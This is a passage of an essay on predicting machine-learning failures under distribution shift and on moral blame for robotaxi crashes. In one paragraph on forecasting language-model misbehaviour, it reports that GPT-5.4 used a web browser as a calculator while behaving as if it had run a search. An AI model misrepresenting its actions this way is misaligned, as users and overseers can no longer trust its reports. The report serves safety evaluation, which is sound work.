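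The goals that agents learn are partly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain color and shape in mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 unfamiliar combinations. They scored every object for each agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents that had trained on one object and then another kept some of their earlier preferences, and training history alone was enough to partly predict an agent's preferences. The experiment used toy mazes and a single network design, so the method is still far from predicting what a robotaxi will do, but it is evidence that behavior outside the training distribution isn't simply random.

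### Changing one thing at a time

An investigator who suspects a cause can change that one feature, hold everything else fixed and see whether the behavior changes. The best change is one for which the rival explanations predict different results. The CoinRun agents, for example, might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

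*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) applied this approach to Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia. The model receives camera images and a record of the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and plans a path for the next few seconds. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the lane, 58.1% of its planned paths ran into the obstacle. To isolate the obstacle's effect, the team used pairs of scenes that differed only in whether it was present. In another test, based on reconstructions of real drives, they changed only whether the car in front stopped or kept going. The model's car hit the car in front in 42.1% of the scenes when that car stopped, and in none when it kept going.

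They then removed the model's inputs one by one. Removing the record of the car's speed changed how far ahead the model planned to drive about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. The model seems to have learned a shortcut. In most recorded driving, a car's speed at one moment is a very good predictor of its speed a moment later, and human drivers seldom have to brake hard for something stationary in their lane. In recorded scenes, where the stationary objects were mostly parked at the curb and the car had no need to brake, only 2.5% of the planned paths ran into one.

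Such tests have weaknesses. An edited input, such as a moving car's data with the speed removed, may itself be unlike the training data, and the model may be reacting to that. Results can also depend on the setting. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed, blurred and scrambled the camera images of another driving model, and found that its dependence on them looked different on recorded drives than in an interactive simulation. A model may also be able to find the same shortcut in several parts of the input. An investigator who covered the metal token in the X-rays and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model did not use which hospital an X-ray came from, when it could still identify the hospital from most of the image.

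Zoox could run a test of this kind on its June 20 incident. If its engineers suspected that the software recognized fire scenes largely by the cones around them, they could simulate the street with the same smoke, once with cones and once without. If the car stopped in time only when there were cones, the suspicion would be right, but they would still not know whether the training data or the training method was the cause.

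### Retraining with different seeds

The developer can check whether the failure was a chance result of training or a more systematic fault by retraining the model several times with different random seeds and testing each version on the incident input and similar ones. If only some versions fail, the training data and method did not determine the outcome, and the developer could have had a model that did equally well on the ordinary test without this fault. The developer would have needed a suitable stress test to identify that model.

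A fault that appears in every version of the model may come from the training method rather than the data. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin whatever the seed, although the training levels fitted "get the coin" just as well as "go right", so the training method evidently favored the simpler rule. To find out which is responsible, the developer has to change the data or the design of the network as well as the seed. Geirhos and colleagues note, for instance, that a different common type of network could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons.

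Retraining the model repeatedly shows how often a training procedure produces a fault, but it does little to explain why the version in the crashed car made its mistake. For a large model, even ten runs may cost too much.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes between input and output. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers. Cercola and colleagues trained one to detect whether there was an obstacle in the lane, and it scored 0.998 on the scale used in the X-ray study. Yet in the same simulated scenes, the model planned paths that ran into the obstacle whenever it was 8 to 12 meters ahead, because the information had too little effect on the plan. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available inside the model, but researchers need another test to show that the model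 uses it.

The team then tested whether the model could brake properly at all. Without changing any weights, they supplied the obstacle's exact position and steered the planning process away from it. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. So the model had detected the obstacle and could plan a safe stop, but had failed to connect the two. If the probe had failed, the natural remedy would have been to improve detection, but for this model, more pictures of obstacles might have achieved little.

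Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, are weaker evidence. Vandenburgh warns that it is typically unclear how a highlighted feature affects the decision. In CoinRun, the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so they did not show how much the coin mattered. They also covered only the part of the system that estimates how well the agent is doing. That part rated positions next to the wall highest, but the part that chose the moves sent the agent straight through the wall. An investigator who had examined only the first part would have mispredicted the agent's behavior.

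A model's written reasoning can be just as misleading. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of Alpamayo's written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance it planned to drive changed by only 41 centimeters. So a log in which the model correctly describes a danger is poor evidence that it responded to that danger.

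Probes require the model's weights, and retraining requires the training data as well. An outside expert who can only run the finished software is therefore largely limited to changing its inputs.

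## Working out what could have been predicted before release

An investigator who knows why a model failed still has to ask whether the developer could have predicted the failure. The developer might have predicted how often the model would fail after a shift, under which conditions, or on which input. With some data from the new setting, developers can often roughly predict the failure rate, and they can find many dangerous conditions by testing for them, but they can almost never predict the specific input. An expert who testifies that a failure was "unpredictable" should therefore say which of these predictions was impossible.

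### How often the model will fail

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labeled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for it. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labeling instructions. One might have expected the old scores to hold, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula fitted them well:

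accuracy on the new test = 1.11 × accuracy on the old test − 20.2 points

For a model called ResNet-152, which had scored 78.3% on the old test, the formula gives 66.7%. Its actual score was 67.0%.

If developers had merely tuned their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, but they didn't. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a bias in how the team had matched the new photographs to the old. Although the team had been careful to avoid such differences, this bias accounted for about eight points of an 11.7-point drop, leaving only about 3.6 unexplained.

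Models' accuracy on shifted data often follows their accuracy on familiar data in a regular pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 models on both kinds of data. When the accuracies were suitably rescaled, a straight line explained at least 94% of the variation in shifted accuracy for nine of the ten pairs of datasets in the paper's main summary. A developer who has tested several older models on labeled data from a new setting can often use the line to predict the next model's accuracy there from its accuracy on familiar data. Without any data from the new setting, the developer can't locate the line.

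Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. They trained models to detect tumors in images of breast tissue and tested them on images from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Models that were right 95% of the time on familiar images scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. A vendor could have predicted that some of these models would fail there, but could not have told from its own model's score on familiar images whether that model would be one of them.

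A higher test score sometimes goes with worse performance on unfamiliar inputs. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut to the right answer, and deliberately made many of the labels wrong. Among models that had memorized all the training labels, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar images tended to do worse on shifted ones. When the labels were clean or the models had not fully memorized them, higher accuracy on familiar images went with higher accuracy on shifted ones, as it usually does. Before release, developers can check for wrong labels by auditing a sample, and for memorization by comparing the model's answers with the labels it was trained on.

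Labeling data from a new setting costs money, so researchers have looked for ways to predict accuracy without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the rate at which two models give the same answer. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows the same line, and agreement can be measured without labels. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that agreement stops matching accuracy and runs higher when the data contain shortcuts, as one would expect of models that have learned the same shortcut and make the same mistakes. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts, so a developer who relied on one of them for a new city would have had little basis for confidence.

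More recently, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new language model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search 35 times per 100,000, instead of the predicted 1.7. The team attributed most of that error to differences between the test software and the live product, and little to changes in what users asked.

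For GPT-5.4, these forecasts worked about as well overall as simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases.

### Under which conditions it will fail

Developers run stress tests on the version they plan to release, testing one chosen condition at a time, because an average error rate doesn't show where the errors occur.

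In automated driving, engineers do this work through scenario testing. A scenario is a short stretch of traffic with settings that a simulator can vary, such as smoke density, lighting, the number of cones and the position of a fire engine. Six settings with five values each give 15,625 combinations. Software testers have long known how to choose 25 runs that include every pair of values at least once. These runs can still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, as the Waymo failure involving a towed pickup may have.

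The driving standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, makes the search for dangerous conditions part of a car's development. It deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, because the system's design or abilities fall short in some situation. (An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults.) ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

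| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm by testing | Redesign the system or restrict its use, then show by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | No action needed | Search for them, for example with long road tests and randomized simulation, until the remaining risk is acceptable |

Once the search finds a hazardous scenario, that scenario is known and the engineers can work on it. The standard allows some unknown hazardous scenarios to remain at release, but the developer has to argue, with evidence, that they are rare enough.

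A company that follows ISO 21448 has planned for the possibility that its cars will meet hazardous scenarios nobody listed, so it can't claim to be surprised that one existed. It may still have searched competently without finding this one, and an investigator should be able to check that from its test records.

Some gaps in the data are easier to search for than others. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) divides missing examples into "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Known unknowns are similar enough to existing examples that the developer can work out the right answer automatically, and all other missing examples are unknown unknowns. For instance, darkening a daytime photograph of a pedestrian leaves the right answer unchanged, so a developer can easily produce thousands of such images. For the unknown unknowns, one suggestion is to run two different driving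 systems in the same car and record where they disagree. This should find many difficult scenes, but it will miss any in which both systems make the same mistake.

Developers should also check artificial conditions against real ones. In the *ODP-Bench* comparison, success on artificial corruptions was a poor guide to success on natural shifts. Simulated smoke may likewise lack an important feature of real smoke, such as the way it glows under emergency lights. A few recordings of real smoky streets would help an engineer find out.

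### On which input it will fail

People are poor at predicting a model's individual errors. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for this task, cites a finding that people barely beat guessing when predicting how GPT-4 would perform. Researchers have done better with assessors, which are models trained on another model's record of successes and failures.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each one demands. From these ratings, plus one for how easy the answer was to guess, they predicted whether each of 15 language models would answer correctly. They compared this assessor with one that used numerical summaries of each question's words and one built by training a language model on the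 questions' text. These are the average scores, on the scale used in the X-ray study, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Questions used for the test | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

All three assessors got worse as the questions became less familiar, and one ended up slightly worse than guessing. Assessors are trained models, so distribution shift affects them too. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) mentions the same weakness in earlier work. The assessor that used demand ratings held up best, which suggests that a description of what makes a question hard carries over to unfamiliar questions better than the question's wording does. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, is now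 two years old. Predictions on new benchmarks were weaker for o1 and the other reasoning models than for the large models without reasoning training.

Even a good assessor can't identify rare failures very precisely. An assessor that flagged 80% of failures and 20% of successes would do better than any average in the table. But if the model failed on one input in 1,000, that assessor would flag about 200 of every 1,000 inputs, and on average fewer than one of those would be a failure. Such flags could justify slowing a car down, but they wouldn't predict particular failures. The assessor also needs the input, and on June 19 nobody had an image of the fire that Zoox's car would encounter the next day.

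### Forecasting the worst case in a larger crowd

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst input will be once millions of people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. In their main experiments, the unwanted behavior was giving instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The method rests on the fact that a language model's output is partly random. A query that gets a safe answer today may have a one in a million chance of getting a dangerous one, and researchers can measure such chances without waiting for the answer to appear. The steps are:

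1. Collect a test set of queries and measure each query's probability of producing the unwanted output.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 10⁶ probability of producing the dangerous output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in queries. The exponent would then be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the riskiest query in 100,000 would produce the dangerous output about once in 60 tries.

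When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts in the misuse tests were within a factor of ten of the truth. That margin is wide, but a developer who had seen no dangerous output would otherwise have had no estimate. Across the range of test sizes, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecast does not identify which query will be the riskiest. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source and did not study distribution shift, so their accuracy figures may not hold if users start asking for different things.

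### Estimating how much nobody has seen

So far the developer has known which kind of failure to look for. A statistical method from the 1950s puts a probability on meeting a kind that has never turned up, without identifying it. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing estimate is:

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of events

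If a robotaxi company has logged 10,000 difficult events, and 120 of them are of kinds seen only once, about 1.2% of future difficult events will be of kinds not yet in the log. At 500 difficult events a day, that is about 6 a day at first, and fewer as the company logs the new kinds.

This works because, if one event is removed from the log, its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only when it is one of the 120 single sightings. If future events come from the same source as past ones, the next event should be new about as often as a randomly removed one. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) shows that the estimate is exactly right on average for a log one event shorter, but it can still be off in a given case. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the typical error for 10,000 events is at most about 0.8 percentage points, and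 it should be much smaller for a log with this few single sightings.

The result depends on how finely one divides events into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied the same reasoning to data from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. With each step, more of the data fell into kinds with few examples. Under a still finer division, about 95% of what the device would meet in use belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. A company that counts "smoke" as one kind will therefore get a reassuringly low estimate, while a plaintiff's expert who counts "heavy smoke at dusk with no cones" separately will get a high one, even though both use the formula correctly. The two sides should agree on the kinds before they count, and choose kinds that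 call for different engineering responses.

A developer who recalculates the estimate every day and releases the product on the first day it looks low will often be relying on a lucky run of results. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on records of AI agents writing software, in which they had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed about 3,000 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one session in ten would produce a new kind of failure. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, though software agents can probably fail in more ways than most products.

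### Why the estimate fails in a new city

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future events come from the same source as the logged ones. Suppose the company's log comes from Phoenix, where it almost never snows, and the company expands to Denver. If 5% of the difficult events in Denver involve snow, then 25 in every 500 will be of kinds not in the log, on top of the usual novelties. The Phoenix data could not have revealed this, because the log would contain the same 120 single sightings whether the next city was Denver or Tucson.

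Li and colleagues' method can correct for a shift if the developer knows how much more common each sort of task will be in use than in testing. If fire scenes will be three times as common in the new city, each new kind of failure seen at a fire scene in testing counts three times. But the test log contains no snow, so the ratio for snow would be infinite, and no weighting can make up for the missing events.

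People can often foresee what the formula misses. Anyone planning the move to Denver would think of snow. The company could also start a new log there, with safety drivers in the cars, and recalculate the estimate from local events. But a log from July would lack snow, just like the one from Phoenix.

### How much testing a rare failure takes

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. If the rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

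*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse than those drivers, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If there were one death, the required distance would rise to roughly 435 million miles.

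A commercial fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in two years. But the cars would drive those miles after release, when the public was already exposed to the risk. The company would also replace the software many times in those two years, and each large change would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still counted as evidence.

Testing by condition requires far fewer scenes. If one scene in 10,000 contains heavy smoke, a company would have to record about 30 million ordinary scenes to collect 3,000 smoky ones. In a simulator, it could run just the 3,000 smoky scenes. If the car handled them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate in that kind of simulated smoke below 0.1%. This method works only for conditions that someone has thought of.

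For everything else, testing will miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of containing one. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an undetectably rare event could do unlimited damage. Developers can reduce such risks by other means, such as keeping the system away from situations where an error would be disastrous, but they can't eliminate them through testing.

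### Which ignorance was avoidable

A developer can choose to remain ignorant of many of these things. The costs below are rough, and vary a good deal between products.

| What the developer did not know | How it could have found out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| That accuracy would probably fall in a new setting | Reading the published research | Almost none |
| How far it would fall | Labeling a sample from that setting; 1,000 random inputs measure an accuracy near 90% to within about two points | Low to moderate, but high where only a specialist can label |
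| Whether a named condition causes failures | Simulating it and checking the results against real recordings | Moderate for each condition |
| How often new kinds of event would turn up | Sorting the log and counting the single sightings | Low, if a log exists |
| Which kinds were still missing | More supervised driving, randomized simulation, other companies' incident reports | Rises steeply as the kinds get rarer |
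| Which input would fail on which day | No known method | No price would buy it |

The legal tests of reasonable care determine whether a developer should have paid these costs, but developers have an incentive to know less. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Sunayana Rane argues that what anyone can foresee about an AI system depends largely on its creators' diligence, and that they currently have little reason to be diligent. A company that never tests its cars in smoke can truthfully say it did not know how they would behave. If that were a sufficient defense, companies could protect themselves by skipping tests. An investigator should therefore ask both what the developer knew and what it would have learned from the tests it could reasonably have run.

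People can also overestimate how predictable a failure was. After an accident, the condition that caused it looks obvious, and they easily forget the hundreds of others that looked just as likely beforehand. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more probable than people who had not been told. Simulating one street with heavy smoke and no cones would have taken Zoox little effort, but only someone who already knew about June 20 would have picked out that street. A fair assessment would consider the effort of testing every condition that seemed at least as dangerous at the time.

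Documents from before the accident are the best protection against this. Lists of hazards, test plans, budgets and incident reports show what the engineers worried about and what they put off. If smoke was near the top of a list and nobody tested it, the developer will struggle to call the failure unforeseeable. If smoke was one of 400 conditions that seemed equally urgent, and the developer tested the 300 it had time for, the omission looks more like bad luck. Where no such list survives, a court can give the earlier records to an expert who has not heard about the accident and ask what they would have tested.

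Developers can also write down their forecasts. Williams and colleagues recorded theirs before looking at the real rates, but after the model was in use. A robotaxi company could record before each release how often it expects its cars to fail, in which conditions, and how sure it is. The record would expose a company that had expected trouble and released the software anyway, and would help one whose careful forecast turned out to be wrong.

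## Judging moral blame when the kind of failure was known but the case was not

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The second requirement is called the knowledge condition, or epistemic condition. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap relies on both requirements. Developers can often foresee a kind of failure but not the particular case, so the argument depends on whether the knowledge condition requires foreseeing the kind or the case.

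### What a blameworthy person must have known

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he is probably not to blame, unless his ignorance was his own fault. If he knew what the button did, philosophers disagree about what else he must have believed. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, have held that he must have believed Mary might break her arm. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt.

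Both sides require only a belief about what might happen, not the guarantee against errors that Matthias found lacking in statistical forecasts. A developer who knows that its cars may hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke can meet even the stricter requirement without knowing the street or the day.

Ordinary blame works the same way. Suppose a builder puts up 1,000 balconies and skips the final inspection of the bolts, knowing that about one balcony in 500 has a bad set. He should expect about two dangerous balconies, but he has no idea which. Three years later, one collapses during a party and a guest breaks a leg. The builder could not have foreseen that guest or that party, but few people would accept this as an excuse.

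One could also say that the builder was fully at fault on the day he skipped the inspections, whether or not a bolt ever failed. On this view, he needed to know only that he was exposing people to a risk without good reason. Zimmerman holds a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, he thinks the consequences of a wrong decision, even foreseen ones, do not make a person more blameworthy than the decision already did. A developer may therefore do little to reduce its blame by proving that it did not foresee the exact outcome, because it can still deserve blame for recklessly deciding to release the product.

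Whether someone at fault is also to blame for a resulting harm depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Miller's *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance* discusses a case from the philosopher Holly Smith in which a secretary reads a spy novel instead of surveying the office staff's blood types for a child's science project. A coworker later bleeds heavily in an accident and dies because the paramedics don't know his blood type. The secretary may be at fault for skipping the survey, but it would be unfair to blame her for the death, which nobody could have expected to result. Similarly, an engineer who skips a test of a robotaxi's seat heaters is not to blame for a later collision in smoke, even if the test drive would by chance have passed a fire and exposed the car's problem with smoke.

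### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The developers of a driverless car may be asleep when it crashes, so holding them responsible requires going back to something they did earlier. Philosophers call this tracing. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, explain it with a man who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. His reflexes were too impaired for him to avoid the accident, but he controlled whether he got drunk and should have known what that might lead to. For a robotaxi company, the earlier choice might be to release the software, skip a test or expand to a new city.

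Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many apparent cases of tracing violate the knowledge condition. In one of his examples, a 15-year-old named Jeff turns himself into a jerk because he thinks it will attract girls. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off employees cruelly. He seems blameworthy, yet at 15 he could not have foreseen the layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that this depends on how one describes the outcome. Jeff could not have foreseen that he would mistreat those employees on that day, and perhaps not that he would ever lay anyone off, but they think it is enough that he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly.

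A description that broad is too easy to satisfy, because every carmaker knows that its cars will sometimes hurt people. Foresight at this level does not separate careful makers from careless ones. On Miller's account, tracing blame to an earlier choice also requires that the choice itself was blameworthy. Releasing a well-tested car may not be blameworthy in the way that getting drunk before driving home is. The description of the failure should therefore be narrow enough to have given the developer a reason to choose differently, as "the car may miss heavy smoke" would.

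### Developers who did not look

Miller describes a doctor who declines to look at a patient's records and then prescribes a drug to which the patient is fatally allergic. The doctor did not know about the allergy but did know that records often list allergies, so this ignorance is no excuse. The same is true of managers who cancel a smoke test even though they know what such tests are for.

A manager who never thought of smoke is harder to judge. Zimmerman and some others argue that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from a choice they knew was wrong when they made it. On this view, such a manager would usually escape blame, and so would many people we ordinarily hold responsible. Critics object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that if blame required conscious awareness of doing wrong, people could avoid blame by not thinking about the morality of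 their actions.

People can also miss something foreseeable without being at fault. In another version of Miller's example, the doctor reads the records, which list an allergy to one chemical, and prescribes a drug that contains it under another name. The doctor knows both names and stops to ask whether the drug might be harmful, but doesn't make the connection. Miller concludes that anyone who thinks blameless ignorance excuses should trace blame only to people who foresaw the type of harm, not to those who merely could have. Companies are especially prone to such lapses because their knowledge is spread across teams. One team may know that smoke blinds a sensor, and another that the brakes depend on that sensor.

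A developer that had listed this kind of failure as a hazard can't use any of these defenses, because it foresaw the type of harm. It has to defend the decision it made with that knowledge.

### Which responsibility is missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems:

| Gap | What may be missing | Example |
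|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their own reasons and actions | A doctor who can't explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
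| Active responsibility | People who recognize a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

Matthias's argument is about a gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this gap predates learning machines, because large organizations have long divided decisions so finely that no single person is to blame for the result. They think AI makes the problem worse, and they worry that people who can regularly escape blame will have less reason to prevent harm. Where the kind of failure is known, the lack of active responsibility may be the bigger problem. If everyone at a company knows that smoke can cause failures but assumes someone else is testing for it, the cars will be released without that test.

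Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, agrees with Matthias that people sometimes lack the control and knowledge that responsibility normally requires, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible. Porter also counts a harm as foreseen if it falls within a known and accepted error rate. If the makers of a cancer test know and accept that it misses 2% of tumors, each of those misses counts as foreseen, even though nobody wanted it. Many harms of a known kind therefore don't raise the problem of responsibility for unforeseen harm.

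For harms outside the known rates, Porter traces responsibility to the decision to delegate a task to the machine. Developers set the machine's limits, regulators approve it and users switch it on. Because it acts in their place, they are open to moral judgment for what it does. They can avoid blame only if they took reasonable care, considered whether the risks were fairly shared, and had a purpose that justified the risk.

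The last requirement is very demanding. Porter imagines Jacinta, whose self-driving car hits a child on the way to the supermarket because its sensors failed in dappled shade. Porter does not think a trip to the supermarket is a good moral reason for imposing risk, so Jacinta could be blameworthy without having been negligent. But people who drive themselves to the supermarket also put others at risk for convenience, and few would blame them for an accident that careful driving could not have prevented. If Jacinta's car is a better driver than she is, using it reduces the danger to children.

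### The careful developer

The hardest case for those who deny a gap is a developer who did everything right. Suppose a robotaxi company knows that its cars occasionally miss unusual-looking obstacles. It has run every test it reasonably could, slows the cars in poor visibility, and publishes its error rates. It expects its fleet to cause four serious injuries a year on streets where human drivers would have caused ten. Then a car fails to recognize a man carrying a large mirror and breaks his hip.

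If such injuries happen independently and average four a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 98%. The company was almost certain that it would injure someone, so it can't plead ignorance. It is free of blame because releasing the cars was a reasonable decision. Matthias's argument offers developers an excuse, which clears someone who did something wrong. The careful company doesn't need an excuse because it has a justification, which shows that what it did was not wrong.

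Matthias comes close to saying this. In a footnote on his cancer test, he remarks that society chooses to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. In another, he allows that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product without properly disclosing the dangers. Both remarks are about the decision to put a machine into use, which people can make well or badly without being able to predict any particular failure.

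Nobody is to blame for the broken hip, then, but this is probably not a responsibility gap. As Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets either, and we don't feel that anything is missing. If the company did nothing wrong, there is no wrongdoing that anyone should take the blame for.

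The man with the mirror may see it differently. He never agreed to the risk, he may not use robotaxis, and a published error rate did nothing to protect him. Fewer injuries overall are little comfort to him. This seems to me a better reason to compensate him than to blame the company, but the company could be to blame if it had distributed the risk unfairly. Porter mentions that a car's sensors might be slower to detect a child with dark skin. A company that knew this and released the car anyway could not defend itself by citing the total number of injuries.

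Part of the disagreement about responsibility gaps is older than AI. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace it to a dispute about whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. On one view, people are responsible if they meet conditions such as control and knowledge, and it is right to hold them responsible only if they do. The other view, which goes back to a 1962 paper by the philosopher Peter Strawson, grounds responsibility in our practices of holding each other responsible, including reactions such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon found that authors who believe in the gap take the first view, while those who deny it are divided between the two.

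On Strawson's view, blame depends on whether the injured man's resentment would be fitting. Majority opinion doesn't settle this, since young children would not become responsible even if most people blamed them. Resentment of a careful and fair decision seems misplaced, so both views probably clear the company of blame for the injury. But resentment would be fitting if the company then refused to talk to him.

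### Luck, answers and compensation

Moral luck is the problem that people often seem to deserve different judgments because of things they could not control. Suppose two companies carelessly skip the same test of how their cars handle smoke, and only one company's car encounters a fire and injures someone. Porter follows Zimmerman in saying that the unlucky company is not more blameworthy, but is to blame for more things. A careful company whose car injures a man is also unlucky, because it has to face him, but this view does not make it blameworthy, because it was not at fault to begin with.

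It owes him something like what a truck driver owes after killing a child through no fault of his own, a case made famous by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an answer. The driver should explain what happened and assure them that he took care, and shrugging the death off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be disrespectful. Kiener thinks people owe such an answer whenever they cause or contribute to a type of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they fulfilled that duty and did not foresee the particular accident.

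Kiener speaks of an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap because so many people contribute to an AI system. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all owe the injured man an answer. An explanation may seem no substitute for blame, but Kiener replies that where people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why we would also need to blame someone, unless their answers reveal a fault. This reply is convincing for the careful company because it was not at fault.

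Kiener acknowledges that it isn't feasible to demand answers from everyone and that it would be arbitrary to pick one person, but someone suitably placed can volunteer to answer. A robotaxi company could name that person before each release, so that an injured pedestrian would not have to find out which of several hundred employees to ask.

Kiener's account does not require a careful person to pay for harm they cause, such as the cost of a victim's hip operation, even if they must answer for it. Whether people have a moral duty to compensate for harm that was not their fault is disputed. Porter notes that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart denied that they do. Matthias expected society to spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

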